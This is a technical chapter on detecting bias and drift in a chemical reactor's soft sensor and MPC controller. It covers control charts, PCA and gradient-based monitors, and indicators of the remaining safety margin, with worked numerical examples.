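Engineers can make the allowance β for soft-sensor bias in the reactor's back-off smaller if they find the bias sooner. To find a bias, they can monitor the model's input readings or its prediction errors.

### Inputs or residuals

Input readings arrive every minute and don't depend on laboratory results, so a monitor that compares them with the training data can detect a covariate shift almost at once. The monitor can't detect concept drift directly, because it has no true values to compare with the model's estimates. For example, an unmeasured impurity in the feed can raise the peak temperature while the inputs look normal.

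Many real changes leave some trace in the inputs. As the catalyst near the inlet ages, the thermocouples there read lower and the ones deeper in the bed read higher. An input monitor may well flag the new pattern, but it doesn't show whether the soft sensor is still right.

Residuals do give that information, but only once somebody has measured the true value, which can take a long time. Choi and colleagues note that semiconductor factories typically physically measure only a sample of their wafers. The reactor gets a reference measurement of its hot spot every ten weeks. Suppose the plant also has a soft sensor for the unreacted feed left in the product. If the laboratory analyses a product sample every eight hours, residuals for this sensor are available far more often. Both soft sensors depend on the state of the catalyst, so a drift in one is a good reason to check the other.

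The prediction model inside the MPC program is easier to monitor for coolant temperature, because the plant supplies the outcome minutes later. For the hot spot, the only available outcome is the soft sensor's estimate. If the soft sensor always reads 1 °C low, the predictions can match it closely, and the residuals stay small even though both are wrong.

### Checking each input separately

A range check flags any reading below the lowest or above the highest value in the training data. It reacts immediately when the plant enters a new operating range, but it misses false readings that fall within the training range, as happened at Texas City. Engineers usually add checks for readings that change too fast or have stopped changing.

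The population stability index (PSI) compares whole distributions. Engineers divide an input's range into bins, find the share of training readings in each bin (e) and the share of recent readings (a), and calculate

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) · ln(a/e)

The result is zero if the shares match. Suppose four bins of feed flow each held 25% of the training readings, and last month's shares, from lowest flow to highest, were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The four terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071, so the PSI is about 0.23. (An empty bin makes the formula break down, so programs replace zero with a small number.)

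A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. Other fields now use the index too. *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models* (2023), for example, uses it to measure the effect of noise on images for autonomous driving.

The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With no shift, chance produces an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1)/(number of recent readings), provided the training set is large. With ten bins, that average is 0.18 for 50 independent readings, well above the "stable" level, and 0.009 for 1,000. Engineers should therefore set the limit by calculating the PSI for many windows of normal operation.

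A PSI chart detects a gradual shift within the normal range and a stuck sensor, whose readings all fall into one bin. It misses changes in the order of the readings, such as when a feed starts to swing faster between the same extremes. Like the range check, it misses changes in how one input relates to another.

### Checking inputs together

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of inputs usually varies together. Engineers subtract each input's average, divide by its standard deviation, and keep the few directions that account for most of the variation. Write P for the matrix whose columns are those directions, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances along them. For a new set of standardised readings x, the monitor calculates

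t = Pᵀx

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = |x − Pt|²

Hotelling's T-squared (T²) measures how far the plant's readings have moved along their usual directions of variation, relative to the normal amount of variation in those directions. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the readings depart from those directions.

Two neighbouring thermocouples might each have a standard deviation of 2 °C, with a correlation of 0.95 between their readings. The readings nearly always rise and fall together, and the variance in that shared direction is 1.95 in standardised units. The variance in the direction where one rises as the other falls is only 0.05. If the PCA model keeps only the shared direction and the readings are normally distributed, 1% of readings during normal operation will exceed a T² limit of 6.6, and 1% will exceed an SPE limit of 0.33.

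| Readings compared with their averages | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 3 °C above | 2.3 | 0 |
| Both 6 °C above | 9.2 | 0 |
| One 3 °C above, the other 3 °C below | 0 | 4.5 |

In the last row, each thermocouple is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which happens about 13% of the time, so each reading would pass a check on its own. But the difference between the two normally has a standard deviation of 0.63 °C, so a difference of 6 °C is more than nine standard deviations from normal. Either a thermocouple is wrong or the temperature profile in the bed has changed.

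Engineers need both statistics because T² can miss a break in the usual pattern among the sensors, and SPE can miss the plant moving too far within that pattern. Neither would detect a calibration error shared by all the thermocouples, because it looks like a slightly warmer or cooler bed. PCA also assumes linear relationships, so SPE may rise at the edges of the operating range only because the true relationship is curved.

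### Control charts for residuals

The simplest chart for residuals, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. It detects large errors well, but a small, steady bias may stay inside the limits for weeks. Charts that combine successive residuals detect such a bias sooner.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent residuals more weight than old ones:

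new average = λ · (latest residual) + (1 − λ) · (old average)

With λ = 0.2, the latest residual has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. Once the chart has been running for a while, its limits are

±L · σ · √(λ/(2 − λ))

where σ is the residuals' standard deviation. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, that is ±0.98σ.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the residuals after subtracting a small allowance from each. Write y for the latest residual divided by its standard deviation, k for the allowance and h for the alarm threshold:

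upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + y − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − y − k)

An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. While the model is sound, the allowance repeatedly brings both sums back to zero.

Here is the upper sum for the product soft sensor, calculated from invented residuals with k = 0.5 and h = 5. After the fourth sample, an impurity makes the soft sensor read low by one standard deviation on average.

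| Sample | Residual (y) | y − 0.5 | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 (alarm) |

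No single residual comes near three standard deviations, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm. The CUSUM raises one on the tenth sample after the change.

The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the shift began and how large it is. The sum last rose from zero at sample 5, and there are ten samples from there through the alarm at sample 14. The estimated shift is k plus the final sum divided by the number of samples, or 0.5 + 5.5/10 = 1.05 standard deviations. These estimates are less accurate if the sum was already above zero when the shift began. In an example in the online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average moves from 50 to about 56.5, but the estimate of the new average is 55.2 because the count includes six samples from before the change.

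The usual measure of a chart's speed is its average run length, the average number of samples until an alarm. The textbook chapter gives these values:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

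JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes the same figures for the Shewhart and CUSUM charts. The CUSUM and this EWMA perform almost identically, so using one of them matters more than which one it is. The Shewhart chart detects shifts of three standard deviations or more faster, and many plants run one alongside a CUSUM.

With a laboratory result every eight hours, 10.4 samples take about three and a half days, plus the time the laboratory needs for the last analysis. False alarms come every 465 samples on average, or about once in five months, but the gaps between them vary widely. In a CUSUM simulation by the software company SigmaXL, the median wait for a false alarm was 255 samples, while the average was about 370. Operators may therefore get two false alarms in a month and then none for a year.

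The same chart is nearly useless for the hot spot's own residuals, because at one reference measurement every ten weeks, 10.4 samples take two years to collect. The only real fix is to measure more often.

After a repair or a model update, engineers can make a CUSUM more sensitive by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while shortening the average gap between false alarms only from 465 samples to 430.

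A CUSUM can also monitor inputs. Suppose one of the two neighbouring thermocouples starts to drift low by 0.1 °C a week. The typical SPE reaches its limit only after about 16 weeks, when the error is 1.6 °C. If the soft sensor's local gain for that thermocouple is 2.0, the soft sensor's estimate is by then more than 3 °C low, which uses up the whole back-off. A CUSUM on the difference between the two thermocouples, using one reading a day, would detect the drift in roughly six weeks, when the error is about 0.6 °C.

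### Charts that follow the gradient of the model's loss

A change in the relation between inputs and output may not show up on a residual chart if the errors cancel. Suppose the soft sensor starts to read 1 °C low when the feed rate is above average and 1 °C high when it is below. The residuals are +1 and −1 about equally often, so their average stays at zero. But if engineers multiply each residual by +1 for high feed and −1 for low feed, every product is +1, so the average is +1 too.

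Gradient-based charts extend this idea to a model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits. The gradient of the loss for one data point shows how much that loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. At the end of training, the gradients average zero over the training data, because otherwise another small adjustment would improve the fit. For a straight-line model trained on squared errors, each component of the gradient is a residual times an input, apart from a constant factor.

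If the plant changes, the new data favour different parameter values, and the average gradient usually moves away from zero. The chart smooths the gradients s with an EWMA and combines the components into one figure:

z = λ · s + (1 − λ) · previous z

T² = (z − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − s̄)

Here s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the gradients over a reference period. These charts are also known as score-based charts because, when the loss comes from a probability model, statisticians call the gradient of the log-likelihood the score.

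Setting the alarm limit requires knowing how large T² gets without drift, which is hard to determine. An earlier version of the method fitted the model to half of the data and set the limit from the other half. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, use all the data for both purposes. They draw a new data set at random from the original, allowing repeats, and refit the model to it. The draw leaves out about 37% of the original points, which stand in for future data. They resample the gradients at these points to simulate many monitoring runs without drift. They repeat this with 100 refitted models and set the limit at the T² value that only 0.1% of simulated values exceed.

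Each draw leaves out only a small sample of points, which makes the simulated T² values vary too much, so Wu and Apley derived a correction. With their settings and 2,000 training points, their formula implies that the uncorrected variance would be about 25% too large in the long run. The control limit would then be too high, and the chart would be too slow to signal a change.

In their simpler test, a straight-line model learned the relation y = 16x + 5, with noise that had a standard deviation of 4. After 200 new points, half of the data began to follow y = 12x + 3. In a typical run, the gradient chart raised an alarm on the 58th point after the change. The average residual had moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and according to JMP's table, a CUSUM needs 139 samples to detect a shift of that size. The comparison isn't fair, because 58 comes from a single run and the false-alarm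 rates differ, but the gradient chart could plausibly be faster because it also uses the change in slope.

The more solid result is that, over 50 repetitions without any change, the new limit kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended 0.1% per point, while with the older limit it rose above 6%. Wu and Apley also tested a neural network that estimated the energy of two masses joined by springs, monitoring only the 33 parameters in its last layer. For the change, they made the masses 10% and 20% heavier and one spring 30% stiffer. False alarms stayed at or below the intended rate before the change, and the chart detected the change at both noise levels tested, though more slowly at the higher one.

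The method doesn't work directly for random forests and other tree-based models, which have no suitable gradient. It also assumes that the data points are independent, as they were in both tests.

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) puts a gradient chart inside a control loop. (A digital twin is a model that stays synchronised with a physical system and guides decisions about it.) The paper's system is a simulated form of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal as the machine deposits it. A neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool, and an MPC program uses the predictions to set the laser power.

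Chen and colleagues added one linear layer to the end of the network, set so that it left the predictions unchanged, and monitored only that layer's gradients. The network predicts 50 steps ahead, but the chart uses only the prediction for the next step, because using all 50 would delay any alarm until every outcome was known. They wanted a limit that only one normal value in 10,000 would exceed. Finding it directly would take about 10,000 samples, so they fitted a curve to the T² values from a smaller sample and read the limit from its tail. They describe the result as a reference, not a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

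Between steps 2,000 and 2,200, the simulated metal gradually changed from stainless steel to a mixture containing 7.3% of another steel. The chart raised an alarm 239 steps after the change began, or about 300 steps when the MPC program also had to keep the pool's depth within limits. Abrupt changes in a simpler test system took 7 and 13 steps to detect. The printer's steps last about 0.036 seconds, so 239 steps take less than nine seconds, but collecting 239 laboratory results at one every eight hours would take about 80 days.

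An alarm in this design also pauses the monitoring, because the network adapts to the new data and the chart then needs a new reference period. In the simpler system, the first alarm came at step 207, and monitoring didn't resume until step 1,056. The new reference period alone took 700 samples, which would be nearly eight months of laboratory results.

How engineers update the model also affects how reliable the chart is afterwards. In 30 runs of the simpler system, retraining only the last layer led to false alarms in 23, and retraining the whole network caused the chart to miss the next change in 9. When Chen and colleagues made small, restricted adjustments throughout the network, the chart missed no changes and gave false alarms in 3 runs.

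### Why a covariate shift can set off a gradient chart

At step 4,871 of the print, the chart raised another alarm, although the metal had not changed again. Chen and colleagues attribute this alarm to changing operating conditions. The nozzle rises as the part grows, and the network had last adapted to data from a limited range of heights.

A covariate shift can move the average gradient away from zero if the model is only approximate. When a model is exactly right, its expected gradient is zero for every input, so the average stays at zero for any mix of inputs. An approximate model's errors balance only over the mix of inputs in its training data. Suppose a soft sensor fits a straight line to a curved relation, with residuals of +0.5 °C at both ends of the feed range and −0.5 °C in the middle, which cancel over the training data. If the plant then runs at high feed for a month, the residuals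 average +0.5 °C, even though the reactor is unchanged.

Ordinary residual charts have the same weakness. Larger inputs can also make the gradients more variable, because the gradients are calculated by multiplying by the inputs. T² can then cross its limit even if their average hasn't changed.

These alarms are still useful because they show that the model is less accurate where the plant now operates, but they don't prove concept drift. Concept drift is the more likely explanation if the residual or gradient chart alarms but the input charts do not. If the input charts alarm too, the cause is uncertain. A review by the same group, *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), notes that wrong physical parameters, missing physics and too little training can all produce the same mismatch. Telling a faulty sensor from a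 changed process takes further tests.

### Practical traps

The average run lengths in the table assume independent samples, but successive readings from a plant are usually correlated. If the correlation between successive residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the EWMA's standard deviation is about 1.5 times its value for independent samples. The EWMA is then outside its control limits 5.4% of the time during normal operation, instead of 0.33%.

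Engineers can sample less often, or set the limits by replaying a long period of normal operation. They can also predict each residual from the previous one and chart only the prediction error, which restores independence but removes some of the signal. With the same correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.6 after the first sample, and a CUSUM needs around 30 samples to detect it instead of 10.

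Control action can hide a fault from the most obvious chart. The MPC program holds the soft sensor's estimate at its target, so a chart of the estimate stays near 177 °C even when the true peak does not. The evidence is in the moves that hold it there, so the coolant temperature and the position of the coolant valve both belong in the PCA model. The reference data should come from the controller now in use, since a new one changes how the coolant and the bed move together. (Engineers can also apply T² to measures of the controller's own performance.)

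Running many charts at once produces frequent false alarms, which operators soon learn to ignore. If 40 variables each have a CUSUM chart with a sample every eight hours, and the charts are independent, a false alarm occurs about every four days. Shewhart limits on 40 variables read every minute would give about 155 false alarms a day.

Combining the inputs into one T² and one SPE chart reduces false alarms. Raising the threshold does too, but it slows detection. Bringing 40 CUSUMs back to a combined rate of one false alarm every 465 samples requires raising the threshold h from 5 to about 8.7. Detecting a one-standard-deviation shift then takes about 18 samples, or nearly six days. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, suggests retraining only after a metric has exceeded its threshold for several consecutive windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of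 a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. The protection is much weaker with autocorrelated data, and the rule always adds at least two windows of delay.

The reference period may already contain drift. Suppose it covers 200 product analyses, about two months of data, and the soft sensor's bias grew steadily from zero to two standard deviations over that period. If engineers centre the chart on the average residual, a bias of one standard deviation will count as normal. The drift also inflates the estimated standard deviation by about 15%, so later shifts look smaller than they are. It is safer to centre residual charts on zero, start the reference period just after a verified calibration, and compare the period's first and second halves before using it.

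That remedy can't be fully applied to gradient charts like Chen and colleagues', which take their centre from the reference data because an imperfect model's average gradient may not be zero. They assume that no large drift immediately follows an update. A reference period can also contain too little normal variation. T² peaked every time the printer started a new layer, and the reference data had to include those peaks to prevent an alarm at every layer. At the reactor, the reference period should likewise include several changes of feed tank.

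### Matching monitors to plant changes

Planned changes are easiest to detect from the plant's own records. The system that Zong and colleagues propose for adapting soft sensors uses shift logs and maintenance records as well as process signals. An entry for a new catalyst or a recalibrated thermocouple can give a CUSUM chart a head start before any residual arrives.

The delays below are rough averages for the example reactor. They assume input readings every minute, a product analysis every eight hours and independent residuals. "SD" means the standard deviation of the residuals.

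| Plant change | Monitor | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| One thermocouple drifts by 0.1 °C a week | CUSUM on the difference from its neighbour | About 6 weeks (16 weeks with SPE alone) |
| All thermocouples shift together | Maintenance log, then hot-spot reference measurements | Up to 10 weeks for a large error, about 2 years for 1 SD |
| New feedstock that an analyser measures | Range check or T² | Minutes |
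| Impurity that no instrument measures | CUSUM on product residuals | 3.5 days for 1 SD, 1.3 days for 2 SD |
| Catalyst ageing that adds 0.1 SD of bias a week | CUSUM on product residuals | About 5 weeks |
| Changed slope, with little change in the average residual | Gradient chart | About 3 weeks, going by Wu and Apley's example run |
| Fouling on the coolant side | T² and SPE, with coolant valve position included | Weeks, depending on the fouling rate |
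| Maintenance | Maintenance log, then CUSUM with a head start | About 2 days for 1 SD |
| New operating range | Range check | Minutes |
| The optimiser's new behaviour within the old range | PSI on weekly windows | 1 to 2 weeks |

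## Monitoring the controller's behaviour and the remaining margin

Residual charts show only whether a model still matches the plant, so engineers need separate measurements of what the controller does with the model's predictions and how far the hot spot is below 180 °C.

### Why prediction error is a poor guide to control

A model with an acceptable average error can still cause a controller to exceed a limit, because a controller doesn't visit operating conditions at random. Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, showed this in a simulation of a laser moving across steel. An MPC program used a neural network's predictions to adjust the laser's power and keep the hottest point between 760 and 800 K. One network had learned only from smooth paths, and another from a mixture that included many sharp corners.

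The two networks had similar typical errors, 13.0 and 14.2 K, on a new path with a sharp reversal and randomly varied power. When the controller used the first network, the steel reached 851 K, which is 51 K above the limit. When it used the second, the steel exceeded the limit by 1.4 K for a single step.

At the reversal, the laser turns back into metal it has just heated, and the first network underestimated the temperature there by up to 91 K. This had little effect on the average error because under random power the metal is rarely close to the limit when the laser reaches the reversal, whereas the controller always keeps the metal close to the limit.

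Poorer predictions don't necessarily make control less safe either. On the same path, the second network overestimated the temperature by 9 K on average, which made the controller cut the power early. Halilovic and colleagues also tried a network that predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction into the next. Its typical one-step error was 29 K, compared with about 12 K for their standard design. With this network, the steel never exceeded the 800 K limit on any of three paths, but it ran cold, and was below 760 K for 64% of the time on the path with the reversal. These are single simulated runs, so the small differences mean little.

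*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model that best fits the data does not necessarily lead to the best decisions. To choose the right action, the controller only needs a model that ranks the best action first. It will still choose correctly if the model overestimates the profit from every possible coolant adjustment by 100 euros an hour, but if the model underestimates the heating from one adjustment, the controller may choose that adjustment when another is better.

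The Harris index, which T. J. Harris introduced in 1989, is the traditional measure of a controller's performance. No feedback controller can correct a disturbance until the process's delay has passed, so some variance is unavoidable. The index compares this minimum variance with the actual variance. If the coolant temperature has a variance of 0.5 and the minimum is 0.2, the ratio is 0.4, and a better controller could remove at most 60% of the variance. The calculation requires only routine operating data and the length of the delay.

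However, the index is valid only for loops with one input, one output, no constraints and unchanging behaviour, as Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*. The index also ignores the average, so a hot spot that varies by 1 °C around 179 °C gets the same score as one that varies by 1 °C around 177 °C.

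### Comparing a controller with its own past

Mallick and colleagues propose a broader measure for MPC programs, based on several control outcomes. They reject cost as the only measure because it also depends on prices and demand and may not reflect other problems, such as constraint violations.

They tested the method on a detailed simulation of a district heating network where one station supplies five groups of customers. Every five minutes, an MPC program plans six hours ahead and sets the temperature of the water leaving the station. Its objective is to minimise the cost of generating heat while keeping flows and temperatures within limits.

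The monitor reduces each 12-hour window to eight numbers, or features. These are the mean and the variance of four quantities:

- efficiency, measured as heat generated divided by heat demanded
- the cost of generating the heat
- the total amount by which flows and temperatures broke their limits
- the total demand for heat

Demand isn't a measure of performance, but the normal values of the other three depend on it.

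Mallick and colleagues used 35 simulated days of operation that they considered acceptable as a baseline, with demand varying from 60% to 140% of a typical profile. They then measured how far each new window was from that baseline, using the same T² formula as the gradient charts but applying it to the eight features. T² accounts for how the features normally vary together, so a high cost that is normal when demand is high stands out when demand is low.

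The alarm threshold was 15.51. If the features followed a joint normal distribution, 95% of acceptable windows would fall below it. Their distribution is not quite joint normal, so Mallick and colleagues call the threshold an informed heuristic. Because one acceptable window in twenty would exceed it, the program waited for three days of persistent violation before adjusting the controller.

The adjustment began with reinforcement learning, which retuned extra penalties and back-offs in the MPC program without changing its prediction model. If that failed to bring T² below the threshold, the program fitted a new prediction model.

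| Change to the network | Result of retuning | New model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaves the station 1 °C cooler than the controller requests | Acceptable again | No |
| Demand moves slightly outside the model's training range | Acceptable again | No |
| Demand moves far outside the training range | Still unacceptable | Yes, and it restored acceptable control |

Each change took effect after three days. In the first two cases, T² stayed below the threshold after eight days, even though the prediction model was as inaccurate as before. Retuning achieved this partly by making the controller more cautious. It restricted temperature swings to avoid breaking limits, which slightly reduced efficiency. A residual chart would still have been in alarm even though control had recovered.

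### When the baseline has thin margins

This method treats operation as acceptable if it is statistically similar to 35 days that somebody chose. If the reactor's baseline came from a month when the hot spot averaged 179 °C, the monitor would not raise an alarm at 179 °C. It could raise one when somebody restored the target to 177 °C, because T² measures distance from the baseline in every direction.

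The violation feature is zero whenever everything is within its limits, whether the nearest limit is 0.1 °C or 5 °C away, so it cannot show that margin shrinking. Mallick and colleagues mention constraint margins as a possible feature but did not include one in their test. Even if they had, the other features would dilute it. If the margin were one of eight independent features, the other seven would contribute about 7 to T² on average, so the margin would have to shift by almost three standard deviations before a typical window exceeded the threshold of 15.51.

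A fixed baseline also goes out of date as the catalyst ages and the seasons change, so some monitors update theirs automatically. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a moving-window scheme in which a new reading that the monitor classes as normal can join the reference data. The program then recalculates the alarm limit. *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) gives the update rule for another adaptive method, recursive PCA:

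new mean = α · old mean + (1 − α) · latest reading, with α = k/(k + 1) after k readings

The baseline is the average of all readings so far. If the margin has shrunk steadily since the first reading, the baseline has moved half as far as the margin, so the change looks half its real size.

A moving window can hide a slow loss of margin. Suppose the reactor's 3 °C margin falls by 0.01 °C a day, and its daily average varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. A chart compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm at three standard deviations, or 0.6 °C. The trend puts today's value only about 0.16 °C below that average, and that gap stays constant. After 200 days the plant has lost 2 °C of margin without the trend triggering the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the trend would have reached the alarm limit after 60 days.

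Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones, even when the baseline is fixed. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) simulated a 2.5 °C sensor drift over two days in a building's air-conditioning data. An ordinary PCA monitor did not stay above its threshold until about the 900th of 1,032 samples.

People also update baselines, and like an updating monitor, they can use past operation as evidence for a smaller margin. The Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, did this with a hydrocracker, which used packed-bed reactors to break heavy oil into lighter fuels. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1998) investigated an explosion there in January 1997 that killed one person and injured 46. The oil company Unocal had recommended a temperature difference of no more than 30 °F (17 °C) across each catalyst bed. Tosco's 1990 procedure noted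 this but added that experience had shown 40 °F (22 °C) to be "well within safety limits", while also warning that a bed becomes less stable as the difference grows. EPA traced the accident to a hot spot, most likely caused by poor distribution of flow and heat, and not to the change from 30 to 40 °F.

### Measuring from the limit instead

An absolute indicator is measured from the safe operating limit, which stays fixed when the plant's normal behaviour changes. The simplest is the remaining distance to that limit. In their last test, Halilovic and colleagues gave the controller a back-off of 13 K, and it kept the temperature below the 800 K limit on all three paths. The hottest points were 791.8, 796.3 and 799.5 K, leaving distances of 8.2, 3.7 and 0.5 K. A count of violations would be zero for each path and would not show that the third had used almost the whole back-off.

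At the reactor, the distance has to allow for the soft sensor's error:

reported margin = 180 − estimate − last measured bias − allowance for drift since then

Suppose the estimate averages 177 °C and the last reference measurement, six weeks ago, found the soft sensor reading 0.3 °C low. If the sensor may have drifted by up to 0.1 °C a week since then, the reported margin is 180 − 177 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 2.1 °C. This margin shrinks each week until staff take a new reference measurement, which gives them an incentive to take one.

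The process industries already have standard lists of safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts them into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for national public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for each site's own use. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety, gives examples of Tier 3 indicators, such as excursions beyond safe operating limits, demands on safety systems, poor inspection results for vessels and pipes, and smaller releases. Tier 4 measures how well the site carries out its safety work.

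These Tier 3 examples are events or findings, and few of them may occur until late if the process moves slowly towards a limit. The example closest to a margin indicator is a near miss in which the process leaves its normal quality window but stays within its safety limits. A site can add its own indicators to Tier 3, so it could include the average distance to a limit.

Another API standard, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), or Recommended Practice 584, explains how to set up operating windows, which are limits on process variables that affect the condition of equipment. It uses three kinds of limit, which Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) distinguishes by how fast damage follows. Equipment deteriorates within hours or days beyond a critical limit, while damage builds up over weeks or months beyond a standard limit.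 Informational limits help specialists follow long-term damage.

The standard covers wear and corrosion rather than runaway reactions, but attaching a time to each limit also suits a shrinking margin. The reactor could have a critical limit at 180 °C that calls for immediate action, a standard limit of ten hours a week above 179 °C, and an informational limit on the monthly average margin. Setting these limits is easier than managing them. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) reports that sites often define operating windows without fully managing them, or let the programme lapse.

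A set of absolute indicators for the reactor might look like this:

| Indicator | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the limit | Weekly average of the reported margin | Relies on the allowance for soft-sensor error |
| Time near the limit | Hours a week above 179 °C | Relies on the same allowance |
| Excursions | Number, length and peak of periods above 180 °C | Rare until much of the margin has gone |
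| Demands on the trip | Each time the trip acted or should have acted | Too rare to show a trend |
| Operator overrides | Each time operators lowered the target or switched the optimiser off | A fall can mean a calmer plant or less attention |
| Constraint relaxations | Each plan that exceeded a limit, and each change to a limit or back-off | Needs the supplier's cooperation |
| Spare cooling | Hours a week with the coolant valve more than 85% open | Misses fouling that the valve has not yet had to offset |

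Some companies already collect part of this data. *Obtaining Operational Efficiencies by Applying Process Safety KPIs* describes how the Italian energy company Eni counts the demands on emergency shutdown systems at offshore installations and the times staff override safety systems for operational reasons.

Counts that depend on people's reports can rise even when the process has not become more dangerous. CCPS notes that near-miss reports often rise after a site starts a reporting programme, because staff have become more aware of hazards. An automatic log of temperatures and overrides avoids this problem because it does not depend on what staff notice and report.

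### How hard the controller is pushing against a limit

Engineers can tell that a linear penalty is about to fail by monitoring the shadow price, but not by monitoring the distance to the limit. If they log the reactor's shadow price as a share of the 600-euro penalty, they will see it rise from 17% to 98% as the price goes from 100 to 590 euros, while the recorded temperature stays flat.

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested whether shadow prices, which they call multipliers, warn of danger better than distance does. They simulated a small vehicle driving through crossing traffic, with an MPC program keeping it away from six other cars. One monitor added up the multipliers on the distance constraints along the planned path, giving less weight to later steps. The other combined 15 detectors based on predicted distance, time to collision and required braking. They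 tuned each detector to raise false alarms in at most 10% of harmless training runs.

Braking early enough could have prevented 309 collisions in 2,000 test runs. The multipliers gave a usable warning in 213 of them and the 15 other detectors in 146. In 85 collisions only the multipliers warned in time, and in 18 only the other detectors did. Chahine and colleagues then repeated the 85 runs with full braking from the moment the multipliers raised the alarm, and 82 of the collisions did not happen. They have not yet compared this with braking at times without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from the braking itself rather than the timing of the alarm.

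The multipliers measured stress on the constraint, which distance alone did not show. A stationary vehicle close to an obstacle produces no stress, while one approaching fast from the same distance produces a lot. Similarly, the reactor bed at 178 °C is in less danger if it is cooling than if a rich feed is on the way.

A process plant is too different from a model car for the percentages to carry over. The multipliers also depend on the controller's own model and readings. If the soft sensor reads low, the limit appears less restrictive than it is, and the multiplier is too small. When Chahine and colleagues combined delayed, noisy and missing readings, the share of preventable collisions that only the multipliers detected fell from 27.5% to 17.0%. A program that finds no solution may produce no valid multipliers, so a plant should log those failures as well.

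### An example with accurate predictions and a shrinking margin

Suppose the supplier adds a self-tuning routine to the reactor's optimiser. After every week without a trip, the routine reduces the back-off by 0.1 °C. The soft sensor is accurate, and the hot spot still varies with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Each extra degree earns 400 euros an hour.

| Week | Average margin | Extra profit a week | Hours a week above 179 °C | Hours a week above 180 °C |
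|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 °C | 0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 °C | €26,900 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.2 °C | €53,800 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.8 °C | €80,600 | 36 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 °C | €107,500 | 58 | 14 |

The prediction charts show no alarms throughout. The residuals of the product soft sensor stay around zero, and the MPC program predicts the next few minutes as well as it did before. In week ten, the scheduled reference measurement is within 0.2 °C of the hot-spot estimate.

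The input charts give at most a hint of the problem. By week 16, the readings from two neighbouring thermocouples, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C, have risen by 1.6 °C. That adds less than 1 to T², whose limit is 6.6. The PSI for each reaches about 0.25 in week 10, the usual sign of a major shift. The engineers check the soft sensor and find that it works well at the new temperatures. They correctly conclude that it doesn't need retraining and reset the reference period, but nobody asks whether the bed should be this hot.

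The trip count is also unlikely to reveal the lost margin. If, as in the earlier calculation, the plant started with one demand every ten years and each extra degree of margin makes an upset about three times rarer, losing 1.6 °C raises the rate to about one demand every 21 months. Even at that rate, there is an 84% chance of no demand in any given sixteen weeks, and the routine uses each week without one as grounds for cutting the back-off again.

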